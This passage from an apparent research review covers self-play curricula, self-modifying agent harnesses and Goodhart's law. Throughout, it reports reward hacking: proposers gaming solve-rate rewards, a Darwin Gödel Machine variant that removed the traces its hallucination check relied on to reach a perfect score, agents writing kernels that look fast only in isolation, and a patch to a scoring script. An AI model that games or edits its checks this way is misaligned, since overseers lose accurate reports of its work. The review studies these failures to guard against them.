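The network's predictions for goals outside the training set were off by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 9 for the expert categories. They were off by 30 points for carnivores, which the agent had not fully mastered. The language model had only 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against extending the findings to real-world settings.

### Keeping goals at intermediate difficulty

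Other systems choose goals by their current difficulty, which requires only one estimate per goal. In *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026), an agent practises in small grid worlds before it receives any outside task. A separate program searches each world for situations that the agent would find hard to bring about. A predictor then estimates the difficulty of each situation on a scale from 0 (the agent always succeeds) to 1 (it always fails), and the system picks at random among those between 0.1 and 0.9.

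The predictor estimates how difficult a task is once the agent has had several episodes to adapt, whereas most earlier systems used immediate performance. An agent that always fails a task at first but solves it half the time after ten tries still has something to learn from it. A system that measures only first attempts would discard the task as impossible.

On new tasks, the trained agent reached more than twice as many goals within 20 episodes as random behaviour or DIAYN, an earlier method for learning skills without rewards. Its average score rose up to threefold over 30 episodes on the same task. When Pappalardo replaced the search program with random wandering, the agent soon stopped adapting. Measuring difficulty after adaptation mattered more on the harder benchmarks. The agent still scored nothing on 60 percent of the tasks in two of the three benchmarks.

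Pappalardo decided what kind of goal the agent could choose. In the main version, a goal specified how many objects of each type the grid should contain. In another, it specified the exact arrangement of the grid. On a test that involved unlocking a door, agents trained on object counts scored 0.75 on average and those trained on arrangements scored 0.02. In a large empty room, the agents trained on arrangements did better.

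The best problems for practice may also be easier or harder than medium difficulty. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, trained a small language model on GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. The model attempted each problem eight times, and only problems with a number of successes in a chosen range counted towards training. One version always used problems with three to five successes. A staged version started with five to seven and moved to a harder range whenever improvement stalled, ending with one to three.

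| Training method | Test accuracy (mean of three runs) |
|---|---|
| All problems, no selection | 64.4% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 65.2% |
| Always three to five successes | 64.5% |
| Staged, at its best point with two to four successes | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates with one to three successes | 64.1% |

Staying with medium problems was hardly better than not selecting problems. Moving on to somewhat harder problems helped in all three runs, but moving to still harder ones undid the gain. The differences are small, though, and the staged version beat a simple fixed order by only 0.7 points.

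The final decline may have happened because the model trained on hard problems for too long, rather than because the problems were too hard. In two of the three runs, accuracy on a separate set of monitoring problems fell by 9 and 12 points when training continued for another 100 updates on problems with two to four successes. Li and colleagues also note that the study covers only one model family and one set of problems.

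One study found that difficulty estimates quickly go out of date. Only 56 of the 270 problems that were of medium difficulty before ordinary training were still in that range at the end, so a system that selects problems by difficulty has to keep measuring it.

### A proposer and a solver

An agent can create its own practice goals through self-play, in which a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and training changes both. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model played both roles, using small Python programs. Each task hides the program, its input or its output, and the solver has to work out the missing part. Running the code checks the answer, so people don't have to write tasks or solutions. The resulting model scored 1.8 points higher on average than earlier models trained by reinforcement learning on problems selected by people.

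The proposer needs a reason to write useful tasks. Zhao and colleagues reward it according to the solver's solve rate s:

reward = 1 − s if s lies strictly between 0 and 1, and otherwise 0.

The proposer earns nothing for tasks the solver always or never solves, and among the rest, it earns more for harder tasks. *More* (2026), which describes a system from October 2026, uses the same rule with eight attempts per task. If the solver succeeds once, its success rate s is 1/8 and the proposer receives 0.875, the highest possible reward. Four successes earn 0.5 and seven earn 0.125.

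The formula gives the same 0.875 whether the solver worked out the answer or guessed it. Suppose a program scrambles a long number in a way the solver can't follow and prints the remainder after division by four. The task is valid and has one correct answer, but the solver can only guess, with a one in four chance of being right. For a chance of success p, the average reward over many groups of eight attempts is

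1 − p − (1 − p)⁸,

where the last term accounts for groups in which every attempt fails. The guessing task earns 0.65 on average, which is practically the maximum of this formula. A task that the solver genuinely solves half the time earns only 0.50.

Liu and colleagues use the difficulty reward 1 − |2s − 1|, where s is the solve rate, which peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. This removes the extra reward for tasks that are rarely solved, but it gives the maximum reward to a yes-or-no question that the solver can only guess at, since guesses are right about half the time. Evidence on whether the change helps is mixed. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a reward of this shape lowered the final accuracy of an Absolute Zero system by 2 percent.

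Liu and colleagues had more success with it as part of a larger design. Their proposer must carry out a task before submitting it, which shows that the task is possible. It also records intermediate steps, so the solver earns partial credit when it fails. Their agent, trained without any human-written tasks, completed 59.7 percent of AppWorld tasks, compared with 62.7 percent for an agent trained on human-written ones.

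Over a long run, a proposer can learn to exploit a reward based on solve rate. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove 3,323 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which software checks every proof. For each unsolved statement, the proposer wrote a simpler, related one. When the reward depended only on solve rate, long statements with several alternatives joined by "or" rose from under 10 percent of the proposer's output to over 80 percent, and the solver gained little from the practice.

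A judge model that scored each statement for relevance and clarity prevented the drift. According to fitted curves, the solver would eventually prove 67.1 percent of the target statements with the judge and 65.5 percent without it. That 1.6-point gap is only slightly larger than the 1.1-point variation in the fits. Bailey and colleagues refined the judge's instructions by reading statements from a long trial run and noting their flaws, so the protection depended partly on people spotting the problem first.

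### How self-play collapses

Lean can check any proof, but a Python task may have no reliable answer, for instance if the program's output changes from run to run. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when such tasks enter the training data. Their solver predicted the output of either Python programs or expressions in a small artificial language. For Python, a filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times.

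The researchers tested seven configurations on each task. The solver's reward depended on either the true output or how much its 16 attempts agreed. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solve rate, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. Before training, the model scored about 14 percent on Python and 53 percent on the artificial language.

| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Artificial language |
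|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | True output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |

Without the filter, every Python configuration collapsed. Rewarding the solver for true outputs did not help, because the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depended on details like the arbitrary order of a set, so a correct prediction for one run could be wrong for the next. Expressions in the artificial language always produce a single whole number, so a solver trained on them stayed near its starting level as long as its reward used true outputs.

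The agreement reward fails for another reason. If 12 of the 16 attempts give the same answer, each of the 12 earns 0.75. If all 16 agree, each earns 1, even if the answer is wrong. On Python without the filter, within about 200 training steps the solver was earning nearly the full reward while getting almost nothing right.

When the solver was rewarded only for agreement among its attempts, giving the proposer access to true outputs made the collapse on Python faster. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily, so the solver reaches a worthless consensus sooner. Both versions ended near zero, so the difference was in speed. This finding may not hold more widely. In the artificial language, the solver ended with a score of 38 percent when the proposer had true outputs and 18 percent when it did not.

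The results for the artificial language come from 150 test problems per run, so each score has a standard error of about 4 points. The gains of 7 to 10 points with the filter on are fairly weak evidence of learning, but the fall from 53 to 18 percent is far too large to be chance.

In runs with the claimed-output proposer and the agreement reward, Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the failed programs through the filter. Admitting 5 percent of them nearly tripled the gap between reward and accuracy in training but barely changed accuracy on separate test problems. Test accuracy was still 65 percent when they admitted 20 percent, but only 0.4 percent when they admitted 40 percent. Yet at the 40 percent setting, an average over a wider mix of test problems was 33 percent, slightly above its starting value, so someone watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

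Even with the strict filter, learning eventually stalled. Late in training, fewer than 1 percent of the proposer's tasks entered the training data. This share stayed about the same when the filter let through up to 20 percent of the failed programs, so the filter was not the cause. Pu and colleagues blame the proposer's limited ability to invent new problems of suitable difficulty. Loosening the filter after 150 steps made the final results worse, so they recommend bringing in tasks from outside. The filter checks only that a task is valid, so it would admit the program that prints an unpredictable remainder, even though the solver has nothing to learn from it.

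### Rewarding tasks that move the solver

*CompassPlay* (2026) describes a proposer reward that estimates how useful a task is. Training on a task shifts the model's weights in a certain direction, which the system can calculate without carrying out the training. It compares this direction with the one that would improve the solver on a set of reference tasks, which represent the abilities the designers want. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions:

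reward = (g · g_ref) / (‖g‖ ‖g_ref‖).

Here g is the gradient for the proposed task and g_ref is the gradient for the reference tasks. Each gives the direction of a training step. A reward of 1 means that the two directions are the same. A reward of 0 means that a small training step on the proposed task would have almost no effect on the reference tasks, and −1 means that it would work directly against them. The system applies this reward only to tasks that the solver sometimes solves and sometimes fails. The reward predicts learning progress on a task before the solver trains on it. Training a copy of the solver on the proposed tasks would measure that progress directly, but it requires many additional training runs.

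The researchers compared the new reward with Absolute Zero's in three coding runs of each. The new reward led to higher average accuracy on both coding benchmarks (58.4 percent, compared with 56.9) and maths benchmarks (50.4 percent, compared with 47.7). The 32 reference tasks were maths problems, which makes the larger gain in maths less surprising. The new reward also requires more computation. On coding, it was slightly behind the older reward after 40 and 60 hours of processor time, and took the lead only at about 69 hours.

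In a second experiment, which used the 3,323 Lean statements, the proposer learned to game the reward. The reference was the solver's own proof of a statement it had already solved. The proposer could see that statement, and repeating it was an easy way to match the direction. At one point, 96 percent of the eligible tasks were near-copies, many differing from the original only in the names.

The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the overlap in wording between the new statement and the original. An overlap of 0.8 cuts the reward to a fifth. Near-copies fell below 0.5 percent, and the solver proved as many statements in 93 rounds as it had in 150 with the solve-rate reward, using 40 percent less processor time. After 150 rounds the lead was small, at 2,031 statements against 2,010. The researchers ran each version only once.

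The proposer could probably still game this version. J compares words rather than ideas, so restating a theorem in different notation or adding irrelevant conditions would lower the overlap without changing the proof much. The padded statements in Bailey and colleagues' experiment show that proposers can start to do this. A fixed reference set has a different weakness, since a proposer might start writing tasks that help with those 32 problems and little else. The gains on separate benchmarks suggest that this did not happen within 200 training steps, but it might in a longer run.

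### Practice at the help desk

The help-desk agent could reasonably choose most of its practice tickets by learning progress and perhaps a fifth at random. The company should keep control of the simulated customer database that shows whether a ticket was solved. If the agent also writes tickets, a filter it cannot edit should reject any ticket that two employees could resolve differently while both following company policy.

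The company also needs to test the agent on past tickets from real customers that are never used in training or by the selection rule. It should report the results separately for each category, because easy password resets could keep the average high while the agent forgets how to settle billing disputes.

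## Changing the agent's instructions or code after failures

Practice and self-play change the model's weights, but once the help-desk agent is answering real customers, a mistake more often leads to a change in its harness, meaning the instructions, tools and code around the model. Suppose the agent tells a customer that she has no recent orders because its lookup tool reads only the first page of her order list. The obvious response is to show the agent this failure and let it repair the cause. Systems that do this automatically have greatly raised their scores, but it is much less clear that the failures they examined guided the repairs.

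### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are almost never available in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test. A coding agent edits its own code, and a benchmark measures how well the new version works. The model inside the agent stays the same.

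The system keeps an archive of agents, which starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. Each cycle begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent that solves a share s of its benchmark tasks and already has c working children receives the weight

1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + c),

and its chance of selection is proportional to this weight. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves a fifth. After four working children its weight is only 0.1, so other agents get more of a turn.

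The system then picks a task that the parent failed, usually at random. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of the attempt, the parent's proposed solution and the results of the hidden tests, and diagnoses what the parent lacks. It is instructed to propose one general improvement, such as a better tool, rather than a fix for this particular task. It writes the improvement up as a request to a software engineer. This request becomes the goal for the parent, which edits its own code to meet it.

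The edited version, called the child, attempts ten tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt 200 in all. The system discards a child that no longer runs or can no longer edit code. It adds every other child to the archive, even one that scores lower than its parent. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Useful changes included editing a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it, and making several attempts and picking the best.

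Because o1 saw the hidden tests, it could have passed on the answers to particular tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they read the logs and changes. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, which was not used in its development, so much of the improvement was real.

### A perfect score without a repair

Zhang and colleagues also applied the system to another fault, in which the model sometimes made up results for a tool it had never run, such as reporting that all tests had passed. They scored each version, out of a maximum of 2.0, with an automatic check for signs of made-up results.

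One version reached 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still had the fault. It had removed the traces that the check relied on, despite instructions not to. Another version scored 1.67 by actually reducing the fault, so a company that deployed the top scorer would have chosen the wrong one. Hiding the check's code from the agent made such cheating less frequent but did not prevent it. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the researchers caught the problem because the archive records every change. Somebody still had to read that record, because the score did not reveal the cheating.

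### Does the failure guide the repair?

*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, October 2026) uses the system's public logs to test whether a revision repairs the failure that prompted it. The system chose which failed task to show o1 at random from the parent's failures. If a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves five of them, the chance that those five include the task shown to o1 is one in eight, assuming that showing it had no influence. The sum of these chances over all revisions is the number of repairs expected from luck alone, which the paper compares with the actual number. Neither the difficulty of the tasks nor the quality of the child biases this comparison, because every failure on the parent's list was equally likely to be chosen.

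The idea comes from a 1943 experiment in which Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or whether the survivors already had protective mutations by chance.

The logs from six runs contain 145 revisions in which the child agent worked and attempted the failed task shown. Twelve of these children repaired the failure, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. Children repaired 8.3 percent of the failures shown and 11.6 percent of their parents' other failures. The 95 percent interval for the difference is −8.2 to 2.0 percentage points.

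Later parents depend on earlier results, which can make ordinary significance tests unreliable, so He's main test works like a series of fair bets. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets each time, at fair odds, that the child will repair the failure shown. If the failure has no influence, no strategy can be expected to make money, whatever happened in earlier rounds. Averaged over a fixed set of stakes, the gambler would have finished with 15 cents, but would have needed 20 dollars to show an effect at the usual 5 percent level.

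Though small, this study had a fair chance of detecting a useful effect. According to a simpler reference test, if seeing a failure raised the chance of repairing it by ten percentage points, a study of this size would detect the effect 96 percent of the time. It would detect an eight-point increase 89 percent of the time and a six-point increase 72 percent of the time. It could well have missed an increase of one or two points.

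### What the null result leaves open

A revision can be useful without favouring the failure that prompted it. If every failure at the help desk came from the tool that reads only one page, repairing it would help with all of them equally, and the test would find no difference. The prompt also asked for general improvements. In one run, three different failures from two software projects led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines. The agent that carried out the proposals never saw the failures.

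He points out that a general edit should still fix the failure that prompted it more often than it fixes other failures, unless all the failures share one cause. That seems unlikely. Some failures may also have had causes that no change to the harness could fix, such as a gap in the model's knowledge. About 17 percent of the failures in the main SWE-bench run showed a recognisable harness problem, either an empty answer or a conversation too long for the model's context. The causes of the rest are unknown.

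The failures most likely prompted generally sensible changes rather than specific repairs. This applies to one system built on models from 2024, and newer models may well diagnose failures better.

### Goals named by people

On SWE-bench, the system sometimes used a goal its designers had written instead of a failed task, such as to stop submitting empty answers or to stop running out of context. Among the child agents that worked and completed at least 50 tasks, every one given either of these goals reduced the fault it targeted. The rate of empty answers fell by an average of 10.3 points in child agents given that goal and 1.7 points in the others.

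These figures leave out failed attempts. Of the attempts at the context goal, 18 percent produced a working child that reached this stage, compared with 40 percent of other attempts. When every attempt is counted, the fault targeted by the empty-answer goal declined in 8 of 25 attempts with the goal and 22 of 101 without it. The fault targeted by the context goal declined in 6 of 34 attempts with the goal and 26 of 206 without it. Neither difference is statistically significant.

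Having people name the goal made no visible difference to the overall score either. Revisions raised the score by an average of 0.34 points when people named the goal and 0.33 when the system relied on its own diagnosis. People may be better at choosing a fault that many failures share, but these logs contain too few attempts to tell.

### How selection can raise the score by itself

If the average revision gained so little, something else must explain the rise from 20 to 50 percent. Suppose that each change to the help-desk agent is equally likely to raise its success rate by five points or lower it by five. The average change then has no effect, but if the company can tell which changes helped and keeps only those, ten attempts will produce about five improvements, which together add about 25 points.

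A typical revision in the main SWE-bench run repaired about seven of the 58 tasks and broke about six. The average gain was 1.1 points, but the real effects had a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, so some revisions helped a lot. A simulation of the runs used the measured variation and an average effect of exactly zero.

| Version of the system | Best score observed | Median best score in simulation | Range of 90% of simulations |
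|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.37–0.65 |
| First agent edits all later ones | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.31–0.59 |
| Always edits the latest working version | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23–0.27 |

In the last version, which had no selection, each working child replaced its parent regardless of its score, and scores hardly improved over 80 cycles. The simulation's settings came from the same runs it was meant to reproduce, so it shows that selection could have produced the results, but not that it did.

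It also offers another explanation for the advantage of self-editing, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to agents becoming better at improving themselves. It found no sign that better agents made better edits, but they did produce more working children, which gave selection more to choose from. On SWE-bench, 49 percent of attempts succeeded when agents edited themselves, compared with 33 percent when the first agent did all the editing.

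Selecting agents by score still produces real progress if the score measures something worthwhile. Some later systems focus on this selection step. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one, the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of a whole branch of descendants instead of a single agent. But selection favors any version that scores higher, whether it does better work or fools the evaluator.

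### When feedback does guide the repair

In two further studies, He gave small models a more direct task. A model answered reasoning questions by following short written instructions, then received one of its wrong answers alongside the correct one and rewrote the instructions.

In the first study, the revisions clearly responded to the failure. When the original instructions were sound, 52 percent of revisions fixed the question the model had been shown, while other failed questions were fixed 27 percent of the time. But the total score fell by 19 points. The average revision fixed about 10 failures and broke about 44 correct answers, often because the model had rewritten the line that kept answers short and set their format. With more generous scoring, the score still fell by about 10 points.

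Revisions did raise the score, by 5.4 points, when He had planted bad rules in the instructions. One rule required the model to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. When the revising model was shown a failure from this rule, it limited the rule in most cases. Another rule required counts to be written in words, so the model answered "five" where the correct answer was "5". The revising model usually failed to recognise this second rule as the problem. In half of the 12 cases it wrongly reported that the rule had not been followed, and two revisions stated the rule more firmly. A help-desk agent might make the same mistake with a bad line in its own instructions.

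The second study followed a plan written in advance and did not let the model change the answer format. For each target failure, the model saw the target itself, another failure from the same category, or one from a different category. Seeing the target rather than another failure from its category raised the chance of repairing it by 20 percentage points for Qwen3-4B. For Phi-4-mini, the increase was 6.7 points and not statistically significant. He also tested an agent that answers questions about a shop's orders by writing small programs.

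The table covers the revisions limited to one part of the instructions or code. Each cell gives the share of targets repaired, then the percentage-point change in score on held-out questions.

| Failure shown | Qwen3-4B | Phi-4-mini | Shop agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target | 69%, +1.8 | 35%, −0.4 | 56%, +11.2 |
| Another from the same category | 41%, +1.6 | 32%, +0.6 | 54%, +11.1 |
| One from a different category | 31%, +1.9 | 29%, +2.1 | 17%, +6.6 |

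With Qwen3-4B, showing the target more than doubled its repair rate compared with showing an unrelated failure, but did not change the held-out score. The repairs mostly helped with the question they were meant to fix.

The shop agent shows the opposite pattern. Its held-out score rose by 11 points, but feedback from a related failure helped as much as feedback from the target failure, so there was no sign of directed repair within a category. The agent's failures shared causes, including a planted bug that made it read only the first page of orders. Feedback from an unrelated failure led to a smaller gain, which shows that relevant feedback was useful. However, the researchers made the repair easier by using their knowledge of where the bug was to choose which part of the code to edit.

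### Research agents that gamed their tests less

One line of self-improved agents ended up gaming the score less, although selection by score might be expected to make agents better at it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the company Weco AI that rewrites an agent whose job is to improve other programs. The agent sees only a public score while it works on a task. The system decides whether to keep each rewrite using a private grade, which is based on data the agent never sees. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven.

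They then tested three agents from this line on writing fast routines for graphics processors, a kind of work that had played no part in selection. The agents saw how fast each routine ran in isolation. Afterwards the researchers used the routines in training real models, testing 38 combinations in all. They counted a combination as reward hacking if the routine was at least slightly faster in isolation but either crashed or lost more than half of its speed advantage in training.

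The rate was 55 percent for the first agent, 39 percent for the agent from step 47 and 32 percent for the final one from step 85. Weco's own agent, which people had developed over two years, also had a rate of 39 percent. The final agent matched or beat Weco's on four outside benchmarks, so the decline did not make it worse at other work.

These percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 combinations out of 38. The overall fall is fairly large for a sample of this size, but the last drop, of three combinations, could easily be chance. The measured agents all came from one run, so another run might produce a different trend.

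The cause is even less certain. Srikanth and colleagues say the rates do not show which rewrites were responsible. One possible cause is an instruction in the final agent's prompts to prefer robust solutions because hidden data would decide the score. Another is the private grading. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had better public scores than the current agent, so private grading did change which rewrites were kept. But to show that it reduced reward hacking, the researchers would have needed a comparison run that selected rewrites by public score.

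The measure also counts an ordinary bug as a hack if it makes a routine crash in training, and it never counts a routine that wasn't faster in isolation. The hack rate could therefore fall because the agents wrote more reliable code. That would still help users, but it wouldn't show that the agents had become less inclined to exploit a measure.

One rewrite changed how the agent was scored. A scoring script failed a whole task whenever a single test case failed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. The patch was sensible, but it could also raise the score without improving the research, so a person should approve such changes.

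### When to keep a revised harness

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, work out when a revision is sure to help overall. Let Z be the share of tasks the agent currently fails, L the contribution of these tasks to the overall score change, and δ the largest average change allowed, up or down, on tasks it currently solves. Then

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × δ.

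The formula covers the worst case, in which every change on the tasks the agent already solved is a loss. Suppose the help-desk agent fails 20 percent of its tickets and a revision solves a quarter of those, so L is 5 points. If results on the other tickets change by at most 5 points on average, the largest possible loss is 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, and the revision gains at least 1 point overall. If they may change by 10 points, the largest possible loss is 8 points, and an overall gain is no longer certain.

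A company can only estimate these quantities from a sample, so Cai and colleagues add a margin for error and accept a revision only if the guaranteed gain stays above zero. This caution can also lead them to reject real improvements. They tested 288 proposed revisions of an agent that solves data-science problems, with 48 validation tasks for each of four settings, and accepted two. On separate tasks, between 26 and 39 percent of the proposals appeared to meet the target, depending on how the system generated them. Meeting this loose target did not guarantee an overall gain, but closer testing confirmed that at least one rejected revision was a real improvement.

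Weco's system had the opposite risk because it kept any rewrite with a higher grade. Srikanth and colleagues acknowledge that a lucky grade can put a worse agent in charge of all later steps.

Validation becomes harder as the agent improves. With δ at 10 points, no revision can pass the rule once the agent solves about 91 percent of its tasks, even with perfect measurements, because fixing the few remaining failures can't outweigh the assumed loss. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that uses the losses measured for each revision, which removes this ceiling. But the remaining gains are small, and confirming a small gain takes many more test runs. The guarantee also covers only the reward that the company measures, which may be as crude as a count of closed tickets.

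### Three results to report

Suppose the help desk tests its agent on 200 past tickets. The agent solves 160 and fails 40, ten of them because the order was not on the first page. The company picks one of the 40 failures at random. It is one of these ten, so the agent revises its lookup tool. The new version solves that ticket, six of the nine related ones and three of the other 30 failures. It also fails 14 tickets that the old version solved.

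The revision solves the ticket shown, so a company that checks only that ticket will keep it. The revision also fixes 67 percent of related failures, compared with 10 percent of unrelated ones, which suggests that the agent found a shared cause. But it is worse overall, because it solves ten more tickets and breaks 14 that the old version solved. The company should send the revision back with the 14 broken tickets rather than abandon the diagnosis.

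The company should therefore record three results for each revision: whether it repaired the failure shown, how far the repair extended to related failures, and the net change in success. The first result is a single yes or no, so it is informative only when the company combines it over many revisions and compares that repair rate with the rate for the parent's other failures. Choosing the failure at random makes the comparison fair and takes almost no extra work. The company should measure the net change on new tickets that neither the agent nor the selection rule has used, and report it for all proposed revisions as well as the ones it kept. Otherwise, a good selection rule can make poor revisions look good.

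If the held-out success rate rises over many revisions, but the failures shown to the agent are no more likely to be fixed than other failures, the company can keep the better versions. It should then test whether examining each failure is worth the expense by leaving out the diagnosis or giving the agent unrelated failures.

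## Why a measured target departs from the intended outcome

A score can mislead even when the agent changes neither its own code nor the evaluator. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, by reinforcement learning. Players try to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed the points would reflect progress in the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

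The success metric was the game score, and the intended outcome was a fast finish. The two normally go together because players hit the targets on their way to the finish line. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps towards a goal that makes the goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour earns the most unless they are potential-based, meaning they depend only on the change in a fixed value assigned to each position. If that value were the boat's distance along the course, the boat would lose as many points for going back as it had gained for going forward, and circling back to the same spot would earn nothing.

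### Four forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms behind this, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises them. All four can occur at the help desk.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because the metric matches the outcome imperfectly, so selecting the highest score also selects for errors that raise it. If the company tries twenty versions of its agent for a day each and keeps the one that closes the most tickets, the winner is probably better than average but probably also had an easy day. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to beat, since anyone who knows how large the errors usually are can lower the score to allow for them.

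In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the agent outside the range where the metric and the outcome are correlated. An agent that closes 70 tickets a day may well solve more problems than one that closes 40, but an agent that has to close 300 may send one-line replies that solve hardly any. Similarly, once the boat began to circle, hitting more targets no longer meant making more progress.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the metric and the outcome are correlated but changing the metric doesn't change the outcome. Short conversations often end with a solved problem because simple problems are quick to discuss and easy to solve. If the company rewards short conversations, the agent can end conversations early, but the problems will be as hard as before.

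In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the metric. The help-desk agent, or an outside contractor paid per closed ticket, might split one request into three tickets and close all three.

More data from ordinary days would help the company estimate how much of a good score is due to luck. It would not show what happens at 300 closures a day, whether shorter conversations help anyone, or what an agent will do once it starts gaming the count.

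### How selection favours error

The regressional form is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that

metric = value + error,

where value measures how good a version of the agent really is. Value and error are independent and normally distributed, both with a mean of 0, and value has a variance of 1. For a version with a metric of m,

expected value = m × 1/(1 + variance of the error).

If the value and the error both have a variance of 1, a metric of 4 implies an expected value of 2 and an expected error of 2. If the error instead has a variance of 3, the same metric implies an expected value of only 1.

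A higher target selects for both higher value and larger error. If the two have equal variances, raising the required metric from 4 to 6 raises the expected value and the expected error from 2 to 3 each. Testing more versions and keeping the best has the same effect. The best of 10 versions has an average metric of about 2.2 and an average value of 1.1. For the best of 1,000, the averages are about 4.6 and 2.3, so the metric's average overstatement of the value grows from about 1.1 to 2.3.

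The version with the higher metric is still the better choice on average, because under these assumptions the expected value always rises with the metric (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*). Ordinary error exaggerates progress but cannot turn it into decline.

That can change if very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, also models the metric as the sum of value and error. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the value's, the metric and the value become negatively correlated among the top scores.

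In a simpler, invented example, the metric is exact for 999 versions in 1,000, but one in 1,000 triggers a software bug that adds 10 to its score. A version that scores 3 almost certainly has a value of 3, but one that scores 10 almost certainly triggered the bug and has a value of about 0, no better than average. A company that tests only a few versions will probably never see the bug, but one that tests 10,000 and keeps the highest-scoring version will almost certainly choose one that triggers it.

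These calculations assume that value and error are independent, which is often untrue of agents. For example, an agent that closes tickets too early both increases the error and lowers the value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal account that doesn't assume independence.

### Whether any proxy is safe to maximise

A designer might hope to find a metric that is incomplete but can never mislead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define this property precisely. They compare a true reward function, which represents what the designer wants, with a proxy, which the agent maximises. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

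J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. In other words, switching from one policy to the other improves the proxy and worsens the true result. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. Any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, so the total number of clean rooms doesn't fall even if the robot skips the kitchen.

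The proxy is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic 40 percent of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, at 0.5 against 0.4, even though its true score is lower, at 0.5 against 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of available policies contains an open set, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same score. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes at least one policy along with every policy that differs from it by a sufficiently small change in action probabilities. This is true of the set of all policies and of the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best proxy score, so the result still holds when only high-scoring policies are considered.

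The proof relies on expected reward being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If these frequencies can vary in every direction, two such sums that never disagree about which of two policies is better must produce the same ranking of policies. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It makes no assumption about how the environment responds to the agent.

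With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, which suggests limiting the help desk agent to a fixed set of procedures. If there are ten approved procedures, the company can check all 45 pairs for any in which one procedure produces more closures but solves fewer problems than the other. If the agent can write its own procedures, this check covers only those it has used so far.

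The definition is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the proxy and the true objective disagree only about behaviour that the agent would never discover. It also treats a behaviour with a low proxy score and an excellent true result as evidence against the proxy, although an agent that maximises the proxy is unlikely to behave that way. Whether a hackable proxy misleads in practice therefore depends on what the agent tries.

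### Where the true reward peaks

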